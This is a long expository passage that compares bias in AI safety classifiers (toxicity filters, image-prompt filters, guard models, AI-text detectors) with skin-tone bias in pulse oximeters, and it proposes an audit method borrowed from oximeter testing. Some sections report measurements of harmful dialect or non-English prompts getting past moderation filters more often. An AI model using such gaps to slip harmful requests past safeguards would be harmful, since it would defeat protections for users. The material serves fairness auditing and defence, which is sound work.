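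The parallel is weaker in one respect, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can change its meaning, while melanin does not change how much oxygen the blood carries. Anyone who tests a classifier with such rewrites has to show that the meaning stayed the same.

### Labels that carry the bias

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced dialect bias to the people who label training data. In several widely used datasets, tweets with features of African American English tended to have higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators called these tweets offensive significantly less often when they were told the dialect.

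Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in all five datasets they tested. Even a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist almost twice as often as those in language associated with White users.

Biased labels are a fault in the reference standard, so testing a classifier against more labels from the same annotators won't reveal the bias. Biased labels can also cause both false positives and false negatives. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

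More recent figures for toxicity models are hard to interpret. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the standard American English tweets. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless when calculating false positive rates, although some were probably toxic. The two sets also differed in topic, so separating the effect of dialect from that of content would require scoring the same messages in both dialects.

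### The same request in five dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the filters that screen requests to image generators by pairing prompts in standard American English with versions in other dialects. They started with 4,616 standard prompts. Of these, 2,400 were harmless descriptions of subjects such as food, animals and landscapes, and 2,216 came from a public collection of risky prompts. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to rewrite each one in five dialects, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts.

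They tested three text filters. NSFW-T is an open-source classifier that flags any prompt with a score above 0.5. LatentGuard flags any prompt that is similar enough to a stored set of harmful concepts. OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service. The table gives the share of standard English prompts each filter flagged, and the change in percentage points for each dialect.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless | NSFW-T: harmful | LatentGuard: harmless | LatentGuard: harmful | OpenAI: harmful |
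|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.58% | 71.62% | 3.79% | 37.27% | 30.01% |
| African American | +16.79 | +16.47 | +4.29 | +15.12 | −3.11 |
| Chicano | +28.17 | +4.51 | −0.96 | +7.90 | −1.85 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | +5.71 | +2.44 | +4.83 | +4.65 | −1.49 |
| Indian | +0.12 | −2.21 | −2.50 | −2.71 | −0.23 |
| Jamaican | −7.54 | +1.62 | +2.67 | +4.42 | −4.60 |

OpenAI's service flagged only 0.21% of the harmless prompts in standard English, and dialect hardly changed that.

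African American English raised NSFW-T's flag rate by about the same amount for harmless and harmful prompts. The filter flagged 88.1% of the harmful prompts and 32.4% of the harmless ones, a difference of 56 points, the same as in standard English. Its scores seem to have shifted upwards without becoming less informative, so a higher threshold for this dialect might correct much of the bias. In Chicano English the difference shrank to 32 points, and moving the threshold probably wouldn't restore it. In Jamaican English it grew to 65 points, so an auditor who checked only that dialect would have concluded that NSFW-T worked better on dialect than on standard English.

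At its threshold, LatentGuard caught harmful prompts in African American English more reliably than those in standard English, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. Kim and colleagues describe the first result as over-flagging, which is an odd term because the filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

The Moderation API erred in the falsely reassuring direction, flagging fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English. Its detection rate fell by 4.60 points from a base of 30.01%, a loss of about 15% of its catches. The base may be low partly because more than a third of the "harmful" prompts concern cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a general moderation service may have no policy against. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect differences in what counts as harm.

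The same service caught 24.1% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German. It caught 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic, compared with 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic. Its false positive rates again hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards that act during image generation. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, made the image visibly depart from the request for about 20% of harmless standard prompts and 40% to 50% of harmless dialect prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image itself, did this for less than 1% of harmless prompts in every variety. A program judged these changes by comparing the image with the text, so the count includes some images that were only lower in quality or different in style.

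### Checking the translations

A prompt rewritten in dialect might score higher because the rewriting made it nastier. To check this, Kim and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English, then compared the translations with the originals. Because both texts were in standard English, a scorer's own dialect bias could not affect the comparison.

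The check covered 23,067 pairs, because the models refused to translate the other 13. OpenAI's service gave the same verdict on both texts in 98.9% of pairs. A language model that rated harmfulness on a five-step scale gave both texts the same rating in 94.9% of pairs, and another model judged that 98.5% had the same content. Among the harmless prompts, Chicano English had the weakest result, with 93.2% clearly keeping their content. The other 6.8% are far too few to explain a 28-point rise in false positives.

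The images are useful further evidence because the two classifiers that score them do not receive the prompts. With no safeguards switched on, dialect prompts produced images about as harmful as those from standard prompts. The largest change in the two classifiers' average score was 1.89 on a harm scale of 0 to 100.

None of these checks shows that the prompts resemble real speech. No native speaker wrote or reviewed them, and a model asked to write a dialect may produce a stereotype. Back-translation can't detect this, because the second model may remove the stereotype when it translates the prompt back.

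### Dialect or mere unfamiliarity

A filter might also react to any unusual text, whether or not it is dialect. Kim and colleagues tested this with typing errors. They first measured how far a dialect version lay from its original, using CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then added random typing errors to the original until it had moved the same distance. If the filter reacted only to unfamiliarity, the typing errors and the dialect should have had the same effect:

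dialect-specific effect = change caused by dialect − change caused by typing errors

Typing errors matched to Chicano English lowered NSFW-T's false positive rate by 0.12 points, so the dialect-specific effect was an increase of 28.29 points. A harmless prompt asking for a photograph of a train at a station scored 0.15. A Chicano English version, in which the lights were "all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93, while five versions with typing errors scored between 0.05 and 0.16.

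Controlling for typing errors removes much of the effect for OpenAI's service. Typing errors alone, at the distance matched to Jamaican English, lowered its detection of harmful prompts by 2.79 points, leaving 1.81 of the 4.60-point drop attributable to dialect itself. For African American English, 1.96 of the 3.11 points remain. The control also removes most of LatentGuard's extra false alarms on African American English.

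The typing-error control has two gaps. NSFW-T does not use CLIP, so two changes that shift a prompt equally in CLIP may affect the filter differently. Typing errors also don't change a prompt's tone, but the dialect versions do. The originals are clipped lists of photographic terms, while the dialect versions are chatty and include phrases like "and stuff", which is informal in any dialect. Informal prompts in standard English would have tested whether NSFW-T reacts to Chicano English or to casual writing.

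The Indian English prompts contained little unfamiliar grammar for the filters to penalise. Kim and colleagues describe Indian English as keeping standard grammar, and the CLIP embeddings of its harmful prompts hardly differed from those of the originals (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is identical). The small effects for Indian English are therefore weak evidence for their claim that the filters do not penalise unfamiliar grammar.

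### Retraining with a few dialect examples

In the audit's last experiment, Kim and colleagues looked for the cause by using their own prompts to retrain the type of model that NSFW-T uses. They kept the amount of training data fixed, varied the share in standard English, and repeated each run ten times. They always put a prompt and its dialect versions together in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not recognise a test prompt from its training.

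| Training data | Average gap in false positive rate between dialect and standard | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | 11.47 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard, ordinary training | 5.24 | 84.6% |
| 99.5% standard, balanced sampling | 3.00 | 90.8% |
| 99.5% standard, balanced sampling and worst-group objective | 2.93 | 91.5% |
| 99% standard, ordinary training | 0.12 | 99.5% |
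| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.00 | 99.95% |

A group here means one variety of English combined with one label, harmful or harmless. The model trained only on standard English still averaged 95% accuracy, which would have hidden the 68%.

Balanced sampling shows the model all twelve groups equally often by repeating the rare examples. Adding the worst-group objective, which makes the model minimise its error on whichever group it handles worst, changed little, so Kim and colleagues credit the improvement to balanced sampling. However, across the ten runs, the gap of 5.24 had a standard deviation of 6.80 and the gap of 3.00 had a standard deviation of 5.56, so the benefit of balanced sampling could be due to chance.

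The evidence that adding any dialect data helps is much stronger. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 40 prompts across five dialects, and that was enough to remove nearly all of the gap. A text classifier can improve this way because it has enough features to learn that a dialect is not evidence of harm, but an oximeter with a single calibration curve cannot.

Forty examples may not work as well in practice. An accuracy of 99.95% suggests that the test was easy. The training and test dialects came from the same language model, and the harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, which makes them easy to tell apart.

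### Guard models in other languages

Guard models have a similar problem with whole languages, as their results in romanised Hindi showed. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares many guard models on toxic prompts in different languages. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Japanese |
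|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 53.1 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 53.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 92.1 | 88.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 49.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 44.4 | 50.2 |

WildGuard and NemoGuard are excellent in English but almost useless in Arabic, whereas Llama Guard 4 does worst in English. Llama Guard 3 performs about equally in all three languages but is mediocre in each, so a small gap between languages doesn't mean a model is good.

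PolyGuard has an F1 of 84.9 in Arabic, but on the hate-speech sentences that Sabadin and colleagues used, it could barely rank hateful Arabic sentences above harmless ones (an AUROC of 0.59). It flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, almost three times its rate in any other language except romanised Hindi. The two tests use different material, which may account for much of the contrast. F1 also does not count harmless texts correctly left unflagged, so if 80% of the texts in a test are harmful, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 89.

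Another difficulty is that reference labels may not match native speakers' judgement. Many tests translate English examples by machine, which may lose local expressions. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used models to generate prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, based on local AI regulations. Five language models labelled the examples, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. Native speakers who labelled a sample agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time, so a guard model that followed the speakers' judgement would be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of the sample.

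*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a near-null result for language alone. The researchers collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. The language of a prompt barely predicted whether a model's safeguards would fail (AUROC 0.531), but the failure rate for each combination of prompt and language was a much better predictor (0.896). Some models failed more often in English. These results concern the models' own refusals, and separate guard models may behave differently, but they suggest that "Arabic" or "Hindi" is too broad an entry for a confound table.

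A whole language may also be too broad a category for testing guard models. *TWGuard* (2026), which examines moderation in Taiwan, points out that developers usually test this way, but a model that supports Chinese may not be reliable on the Chinese that people write in Taiwan.

### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors have an advantage for studying bias, although they are not strictly safety classifiers. Almost all text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is human work, so the correct label for it is nearly certain and almost any flag is a false positive.

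Liang and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2023. As Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) recount in *Different Time, Different Language*, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The proposed mechanism was predictability. A language model assigns each token (a word or part of one) a probability given the preceding text, and the average surprise is

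entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

AI-written text and the English of people with a limited vocabulary both tend to have low entropy, so a detector that relies on entropy confuses the two.

Al Ali and colleagues tested this explanation in Czech and found the reverse. Essays by non-native writers had an average entropy of 3.48, against 3.19 for native schoolchildren. Grammatical mistakes make a text more surprising, and Czech, with its many word endings, gives writers more chances to make them. In the English essays from 2023, limited vocabulary mattered more than mistakes, and average entropy was 2.50 for non-native writers and 2.99 for native ones.

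The detectors also showed no consistent bias against non-native Czech writers. A commercial detector, Plagramme, flagged 2% of their essays and 1% of the native ones. Among advanced writers, it flagged none of the non-native essays and one of the 29 native ones. On the English essays, it still flagged 23.1% of the non-native texts and none of the native ones. That is well below 61.3%, but it is the result for one detector, and its developers could have trained it on these essays, which had been available since 2023. Its scores on them were almost unrelated to entropy, so the remaining gap has some other cause.

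One of the detectors that Al Ali and colleagues built themselves seemed biased at first. It correctly classified 71.6% of the native schoolchildren's essays and 52.4% of the non-native ones. They then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, its accuracy on the native essays fell to 42.4%, and the apparent bias reversed.

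*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors trained on English on Kazakh text and found much larger errors. One flagged 81.4% of human passages and had an AUROC of 0.292, so it usually gave human text a higher score than AI text. Another flagged 25.5% of human passages but 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. Length seems to matter in English too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

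Whether a disputed flag is an error can depend on what the detector is supposed to measure. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 64–80% and 38–49%, respectively, of academic abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. Those flags are correct if the question is whether an AI helped write or edit the text, but wrong if a university wants to know whether the student did the work. People writing in a second language are more exposed to this error if they use AI to translate or correct their English.

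### Which way a dialect pushes a score

When a study compares different groups of writers, topic or age could always explain the difference between them. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same documents. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents from an editing company, each as its non-native author wrote it and as a native English speaker corrected it. The company employs one of the three researchers.

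Editing lowered the detector MAGE's false positive rate on documents from before ChatGPT from 16.7% to 7.6%, as would be expected if detectors simply penalised non-native English. But the same edits raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and for LastDE+ from 19.9% to 27.3%. The paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes elsewhere, but the directions are the same.

The overall rates ranged from 0% to 100%, probably because every detector used the same threshold. The 0% rate isn't evidence of a good detector, because Park and colleagues included no text known to be AI-written, and a detector that never flags anything would also score 0%.

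Dialect differs most from skin pigmentation in the direction of its effect, which varies between classifiers. Melanin pushes the reading in the same direction in every oximeter with the usual lamps. NSFW-T and LatentGuard flagged a larger share of harmful prompts when the prompts were in African American English, while OpenAI's service flagged a smaller share. Replacing NSFW-T with OpenAI's service would spare speakers of the dialect nearly all the false alarms, but harmful prompts in the dialect would then be more likely to get through than the same prompts in standard English.

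For African American English, the direction column of a confound table therefore needs a separate entry for each classifier, based on tests with both harmful and harmless text. An entry goes out of date when developers retrain the classifier, since about 40 new examples were enough to change the result in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

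## How pulse oximeters are tested against arterial blood

Laboratories get the figures for the size column of a pulse oximeter confound table from controlled desaturation studies. They lower the oxygen level in healthy volunteers' blood and compare each oximeter reading with a sample of arterial blood. Manufacturers use these studies to show regulators that a device is accurate. The measurements are good, but the usual way of summarising them can hide a large error in a small subgroup.

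### Lowering the oxygen in steps

According to *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data*, researchers at the Hypoxia Lab of the University of California, San Francisco, start a session by comparing the volunteer's skin colour with a chart and measuring it with a spectrophotometer. They also record finger size. They then place a thin tube in the artery at the wrist so that they can draw blood repeatedly, and put the test oximeters on the volunteer.

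The volunteer breathes a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, and the researchers reduce the share of oxygen in steps until saturation falls to about 70%. At each step they wait until saturation is steady, because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the finger and an oximeter usually averages its signal over several seconds. While saturation is falling, even an accurate device lags and seems to read too high. The researchers then draw blood, record what each oximeter shows at that moment, and measure the sample with a co-oximeter. If a device shows 84% and the co-oximeter shows 81%, the error is +3 points.

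The US Food and Drug Administration's draft of new test recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), contains several precautions for such studies. At least 30% of the pairs of readings should fall in each of the ranges 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100%. Otherwise a manufacturer could improve its result by taking most samples near 100%, where errors are small. Nobody whose data helped fit the calibration curve should take part, just as developers should not test a classifier on its training examples. The analysis should include every enrolled volunteer and every pair, with a count of the incomplete ones. This makes it harder to drop the people on whom the device did badly, which matters because manufacturers can oversee their own tests.

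### What ARMS measures, and what it can conceal

Regulators have mostly judged the results by ARMS. To calculate it, the laboratory squares every error, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result combines two kinds of error:

ARMS² = bias² + SD²

Bias is the average error, and SD is the standard deviation of the errors. A device that always reads exactly 2 points too high has an ARMS of 2, and so does a device that is right on average but has an SD of 2. Subtracting 2 from every reading would eliminate the first device's error but increase the second's.

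For a user, ARMS is roughly a margin of error. The FDA's 2023 discussion paper *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices* puts the typical ARMS of recently cleared devices at 2% to 3%. This means about 66% of test readings fall within 2 to 3 points of the blood value, and about 95% within 4 to 6. A device with an ARMS of 3% could therefore show 92% when the patient's true saturation is 86%.

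The trouble starts when a laboratory pools different people. Suppose it tests ten volunteers, and the errors have an SD of 2 points in each of them. The device has no bias on eight of them and reads 3 points too high on the other two, who have dark skin. The average squared error is 4 for the eight and 9 + 4 = 13 for the two:

Pooled ARMS = √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13) = √5.8 = 2.4

ARMS for the two dark-skinned volunteers = √13 = 3.6

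With a limit of 3%, the device passes, though it would fail if the laboratory tested it only on people like those two.

Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers helps surprisingly little. If they made up a quarter of the group, the pooled ARMS would be 2.5, and if they made up half, it would be 2.9. A device summary on Innolitics' website describes a study of 12 volunteers, six with dark skin, that found an ARMS of 2.08. That figure would fit a device with an SD of 2.08 and no bias on anyone. It would fit equally well a device with an SD of 1.5, no bias on the six lighter-skinned volunteers and a bias of 2 points on the other six. A reader needs the bias for each group to tell these apart.

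### From ten volunteers to 150

The table compares the 2013 guidance from the FDA with the 2025 draft.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Pairs of readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Skin tone | At least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15%, whichever is larger | At least 25% in each of three skin-tone groups |
| ARMS | At most 3.0%, or 3.5% for ear clips and for sensors that use reflected light | Below 3% for every type of sensor, with 95% confidence |
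| Difference in bias between skin tones | No limit | Below 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85% and below 1.5 points above that, with 95% confidence |

*Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a *Lancet Global Health* commission, points out that two people are too few to measure a difference in bias. If volunteers' average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a comparison of two dark-skinned people with eight light-skinned ones has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7 points. Even if the laboratory measured no difference, the real one could be 2.7 points.

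In 2023 the FDA was considering a minimum of 24 volunteers and 480 pairs, with six people in the lightest group and nine in each of the others. On the same assumption, the confidence interval would extend about 1.7 points either side of the estimated difference. That proposal applied the 1.5-point limit to the estimated difference itself, whereas the draft applies it to the end of the confidence interval. In this example, a study with 24 volunteers would therefore fail the draft's test even if it measured no difference. With 38 people in each group, about a quarter of 150, the interval would extend 0.7 points either side.

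The draft defines skin tone in two ways. Staff first compare the volunteer's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and place the person in one of three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). They also use an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle, or ITA, from the skin's lightness L* and yellowness b*:

ITA = (180/π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

At a yellowness of 20, skin with a lightness of 70 has an ITA of 45°, which is light, and skin with a lightness of 30 has an ITA of −45°, which is dark. The limits on bias apply to the largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups and to the change in bias over 100° of ITA. Staff measure ITA where the sensor's light enters the finger. The site matters because a person with a dark forehead can have a much lighter fingertip.

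The draft was not final as of October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included pulse oximeters only on its "Under Construction" list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final guidance is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. The 2013 guidance remains in effect until then. Neither version binds manufacturers, and the draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness. According to MedTech Dive, these include many of the devices sold in pharmacies and online.

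Manufacturers' response to the 2013 guidance gives some reason to doubt that voluntary rules are enough. MedTech Dive cites a JAMA study that examined the public summaries for devices submitted after the guidance and found that few manufacturers reported the diversity of their volunteers, although the number was rising. Some also seemed to confuse skin tone with race or national origin. Kadija Ferryman, who led the study, said in a press release quoted by Sleep Review that it showed "the limits of voluntary guidance alone".

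The international standard has changed faster. Martin and colleagues point out that its 2017 edition required only ten people, had no requirement on skin tone and relied on ARMS alone. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists that edition as withdrawn on 10 April 2026. Its replacement, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), has an annex on "pigmentation differential bias" and sample size, according to the contents page published by the German institute DIN. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Pologe and colleagues report that a 2025 draft of the new edition called for at least 24 volunteers, with six from the three darkest Monk shades and six from the lightest. If the published standard kept that number, the FDA's draft calls for about six times as many.

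### The same average error, different misses

Even a correct ARMS for each group would not show how many cases of low oxygen a device misses. Suppose a patient's SaO2 is 91%, an alarm sounds when the display shows 92% or less, and the errors are normally distributed with an SD of 1.5 points. With no bias, the alarm misses about 25% of such cases. With a bias of +1.5 points, the average display is 92.5% and the alarm misses 63%. The last column of the table shows how often the alarm sounds for a patient whose SaO2 is 94%, who does not need it.

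| Bias | ARMS | Missed at SaO2 91% | False alarms at SaO2 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 points | 2.1 | 5% | 37% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 25% | 9% |
| +1.5 points | 2.1 | 63% | 1% |

All these devices would pass a 3% limit comfortably. Two of them have the same ARMS, because squaring removes the sign of the error, yet one misses about 13 times as many cases as the other. (If the display rounds to whole numbers, the misses with a bias of 0 and +1.5 fall to 16% and 50%, but the gap between them stays almost as wide.)

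The difference between a bias of 0 and +1.5 is exactly the draft's limit for saturations above 85%. An oximeter at this limit could therefore miss 25% of these cases in people with light skin and 63% in people with dark skin. Martin and colleagues found that ARMS did not reflect such differences in misses among hospital patients, and they suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria.

The draft is somewhat stricter than its 1.5-point limit suggests, because the whole confidence interval has to lie below that limit. A device with a true difference of 1.5 points would almost always fail. If the interval extends 0.7 points either way, as in the example with 38 people per group, the measured difference must be below 0.8 points. But a difference of 0.8 points would still raise the misses from 25% to 45%.

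The looser limit of 3.5 points at low saturations affects this alarm less. If a patient is at 85% and the display reads 3.5 points too high, it will usually show about 88% or 89%, and the alarm will fail to sound only about 1% of the time. The error matters more to a doctor who uses the reading to judge how short of oxygen the patient is.

In its 2023 paper, the FDA justified both limits by the "current limits of the pulse oximeter technology". It did not derive them from the harm that missed cases cause. That is a reasonable basis for a rule that manufacturers can meet now, but it means that "non-disparate performance", the draft's term for passing, does not show that an oximeter meets patients' needs.

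### Objections to the draft

Michael Lipnick, Odinakachukwu Ehie, Elizabeth Igaga and colleagues criticised the draft in JAMA. They call it a significant improvement and object mostly to its side effects and loopholes. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces most of their article.

They worry most about the number 150. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could run such studies soon, because the studies are expensive and few laboratories in the world can do them. The market might shrink and prices might rise, and a patient with no oximeter is worse off than one with a slightly biased oximeter. They also argue that no single number suits every device.

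The statistics support them on that last point. For an 80% chance of passing, which is the minimum that the FDA recommends, each skin-tone group needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × SD / (limit − true difference))²

Here SD is the variation between people's average errors, and 2.8 combines the 95% confidence requirement with the 80% chance. With a limit of 1.5 points, a true difference of 0.5 and an SD of 1.5, the study needs 36 people per group, close to the 38 in a study of 150. If the SD is only 1, it needs 16 per group. If the SD is 1.5 and the true difference is 1 point, it needs 142 per group. A total of 150 is therefore about right for a mid-range device, more than needed if errors vary little between people, and far too few if the true difference is near the limit.

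Lipnick and colleagues prefer an adaptive study, in which the laboratory adjusts the number of volunteers as results come in. The FDA's draft already permits this when a device's variability or accuracy is uncertain. They accept that, but want the FDA to state a minimum size for such a study. This seems the easiest of their objections to meet, and a clear minimum would preserve most of the benefit of the larger study for devices that need it.

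They also object to manufacturers' common practice of warming volunteers' hands during testing, which increases blood flow and gives the oximeter a stronger signal than it would get from many patients. Some data suggest that warming can mask a difference between skin tones. That would fit the volunteer experiments in which low perfusion and dark skin together produced the most missed diagnoses. The draft recommends that manufacturers disclose the range of signal strength in their volunteers but does not rule out warming. Disclosure would let an expert recognise an unusually favourable test, but it would not show how the device performs on cold fingers.

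Another complaint is about how dark skin is defined. A person assigns volunteers to the three groups by comparing their foreheads with a chart, and only half of the darkest group must have an ITA of −50° or less. Since that group can be as small as 25% of the volunteers, a study of 150 people could pass with only 19 whose skin is dark by an objective measure. The FDA can partly answer this complaint, because raters agree closely when they use the Monk scale, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, and the limit on bias over 100° of ITA does not depend on anyone's choice of group. But the bias is calculated by fitting a statistical model to the volunteers' data, so if few of them have very dark fingers, the result for such fingers depends on few people or on extrapolation. Objective boundaries for the groups would be an easy improvement.

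Lipnick and colleagues consider the limits of 3.5 and 1.5 points poorly validated too, because they rest largely on assumptions and preliminary data from one or two oximeters. They also doubt that better figures will reach the people who need them, since few clinicians read the leaflet in the box or know what ARMS means. They propose a code on the device that links to its test results in plain language. The FDA instead proposes a statement on the package that the oximeter performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones. Buyers are unlikely to realize that this statement allows a difference in missed cases of 20 points or more.

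### What the design leaves out

All the volunteers are healthy. The FDA prefers healthy volunteers for the main test because laboratory studies can cover a wider range of saturations than studies of patients. Lipnick and colleagues concede that trials in patients are difficult, since well-equipped hospitals rarely leave anyone at a stable low saturation. They would instead make laboratory conditions more like hospital conditions.

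In patients, oximeters can exceed the error limit that they meet in the laboratory. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three oximeters on 100 patients with saturations between 86% and 100%, a range in which errors are usually small. The ARMS was 2.91% for the Nihon Kohden device, 3.36% for the G-Tech and 3.61% for the Multilaser. It is unclear how much of the error came from illness, because the same devices were not also tested in a parallel desaturation study.

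Low perfusion is common in such patients, but the draft's way of testing accuracy under that condition is weak. For devices labeled as accurate at low perfusion, one recommended method is a functional tester, an instrument that feeds the oximeter an artificial signal, typically with a pulse of 0.3% of the light. But the draft also warns that functional testers are unsuitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy, because they may not reproduce everything in a living finger that affects the reading. A manufacturer that warmed its volunteers' hands could therefore leave the combination of dark skin and low perfusion untested.

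Testing stops at 70% saturation, where errors are still growing. *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction* tested devices down to 60%. As saturation fell from 100% to 60%, the ARMS rose from 1.53% to 4.57% for a Masimo fingertip device and from 2.27% to 7.26% for an Apple Watch. The study was small and included nobody with dark or very dark skin, so it cannot show how much larger the errors would be for them. A patient at 65% needs urgent help whether the display shows 65% or 72%, but an error of that size could hide whether treatment is working.

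The test does not cover carbon monoxide. Adding blood that contains it would not help much, because the reference is functional saturation, which hides most of the error that carbon monoxide causes.

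## How to run the same test on a safety classifier

An auditor can test a safety classifier much as laboratories test oximeters. The auditor changes one property of a message in steps and compares the classifier's output at each step with a label from another source. Researchers have used most parts of this audit separately. The label is the hardest part to obtain, because no instrument measures harm the way a blood test measures oxygen.

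In an invented example, a company runs a filter meant to flag messages to its chatbot if they threaten real violence. Staff suspect that it flags too much video-game talk, such as "how do I kill the second boss". The table pairs each step of their audit with an oximeter counterpart.

| Step | Oximeter counterpart | Audit of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| State the target quantity | Functional saturation of arterial blood | Whether the writer threatens a real person |
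| Obtain reference labels | Co-oximeter measurement | Labels from people who cannot see the filter's verdict |
| Build pairs that differ only in the confound | Pigmented and unpigmented skin on the same pig | "Kill the second boss" and "get past the second boss" |
| Vary its strength in steps | Skin tones from light to dark | None, one, two or three violent game terms |
| Add a control disturbance of equal size | A grey filter that dims both colours equally | The same number of peaceful game terms |
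| Test combinations | Dark skin with low perfusion | Violent game terms in very short messages |
| Oversample the cases that matter most | A minimum share of readings at 70–80% | Messages that score near the threshold |
| Report both error rates for each subgroup | Missed low oxygen and false alarms, by skin tone | Missed threats and false alarms, by number of terms |

### Choosing and altering the messages

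The auditor should write down the target before testing, because the classifier's developers may have had a different one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models and guard models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. Google's guard model ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, but its policy covers only four types of harm. Some of those misses therefore come from gaps in the policy, which better detection would not fix.

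Comparing paired messages rules out most other explanations, such as differences in the writers' ages or spelling. Harmful pairs are harder to write than harmless ones because a small change in wording can change the meaning. "I'll shoot you after work" is a threat, but "I'll shoot you in the lobby" may be about a game. Someone has to check that each altered message still means the same as the original, as Kim and colleagues did by translating their dialect prompts back.

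Varying the strength of the confound shows whether the error grows with it. If the false positive rate rises steadily with each added violent game term, the terms are probably responsible. The control tests whether any game talk raises the rate. If "level" and "controller" raise it as much as "kill" and "headshot", violent vocabulary is not the cause. Typing errors served as the same kind of control in the dialect audit.

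An auditor cannot test every combination, since eight properties that are each present or absent already give 256. A sensible place to start is with properties that often occur together in real messages.

Messages that score near the threshold deserve extra attention because only their verdicts are likely to change. If game terms raise every score by 0.1, the verdict changes only for messages that previously scored less than 0.1 below the threshold. The auditor can use the scores of the unaltered messages to include more of these in the test, but then has to weight the results to match real traffic. Suppose 5% of real harmless messages lie near the threshold and make up half of the test, and the terms cause new false alarms in 30% of them and 1% of the rest. The unweighted rate of new false alarms is 15.5%, while the weighted rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%.

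Some classifiers produce almost no scores near the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. An auditor of such a guard can count changed verdicts but can't rely on scores drifting towards the threshold as an early warning.

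The test messages should also differ from those that the developers used to set the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents, with a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate examples. When the guardrail was tested on 192 new legitimate replies from each of two models, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. An audit that reused the original examples would have missed these false alarms. The new examples differed in both task template and source format, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

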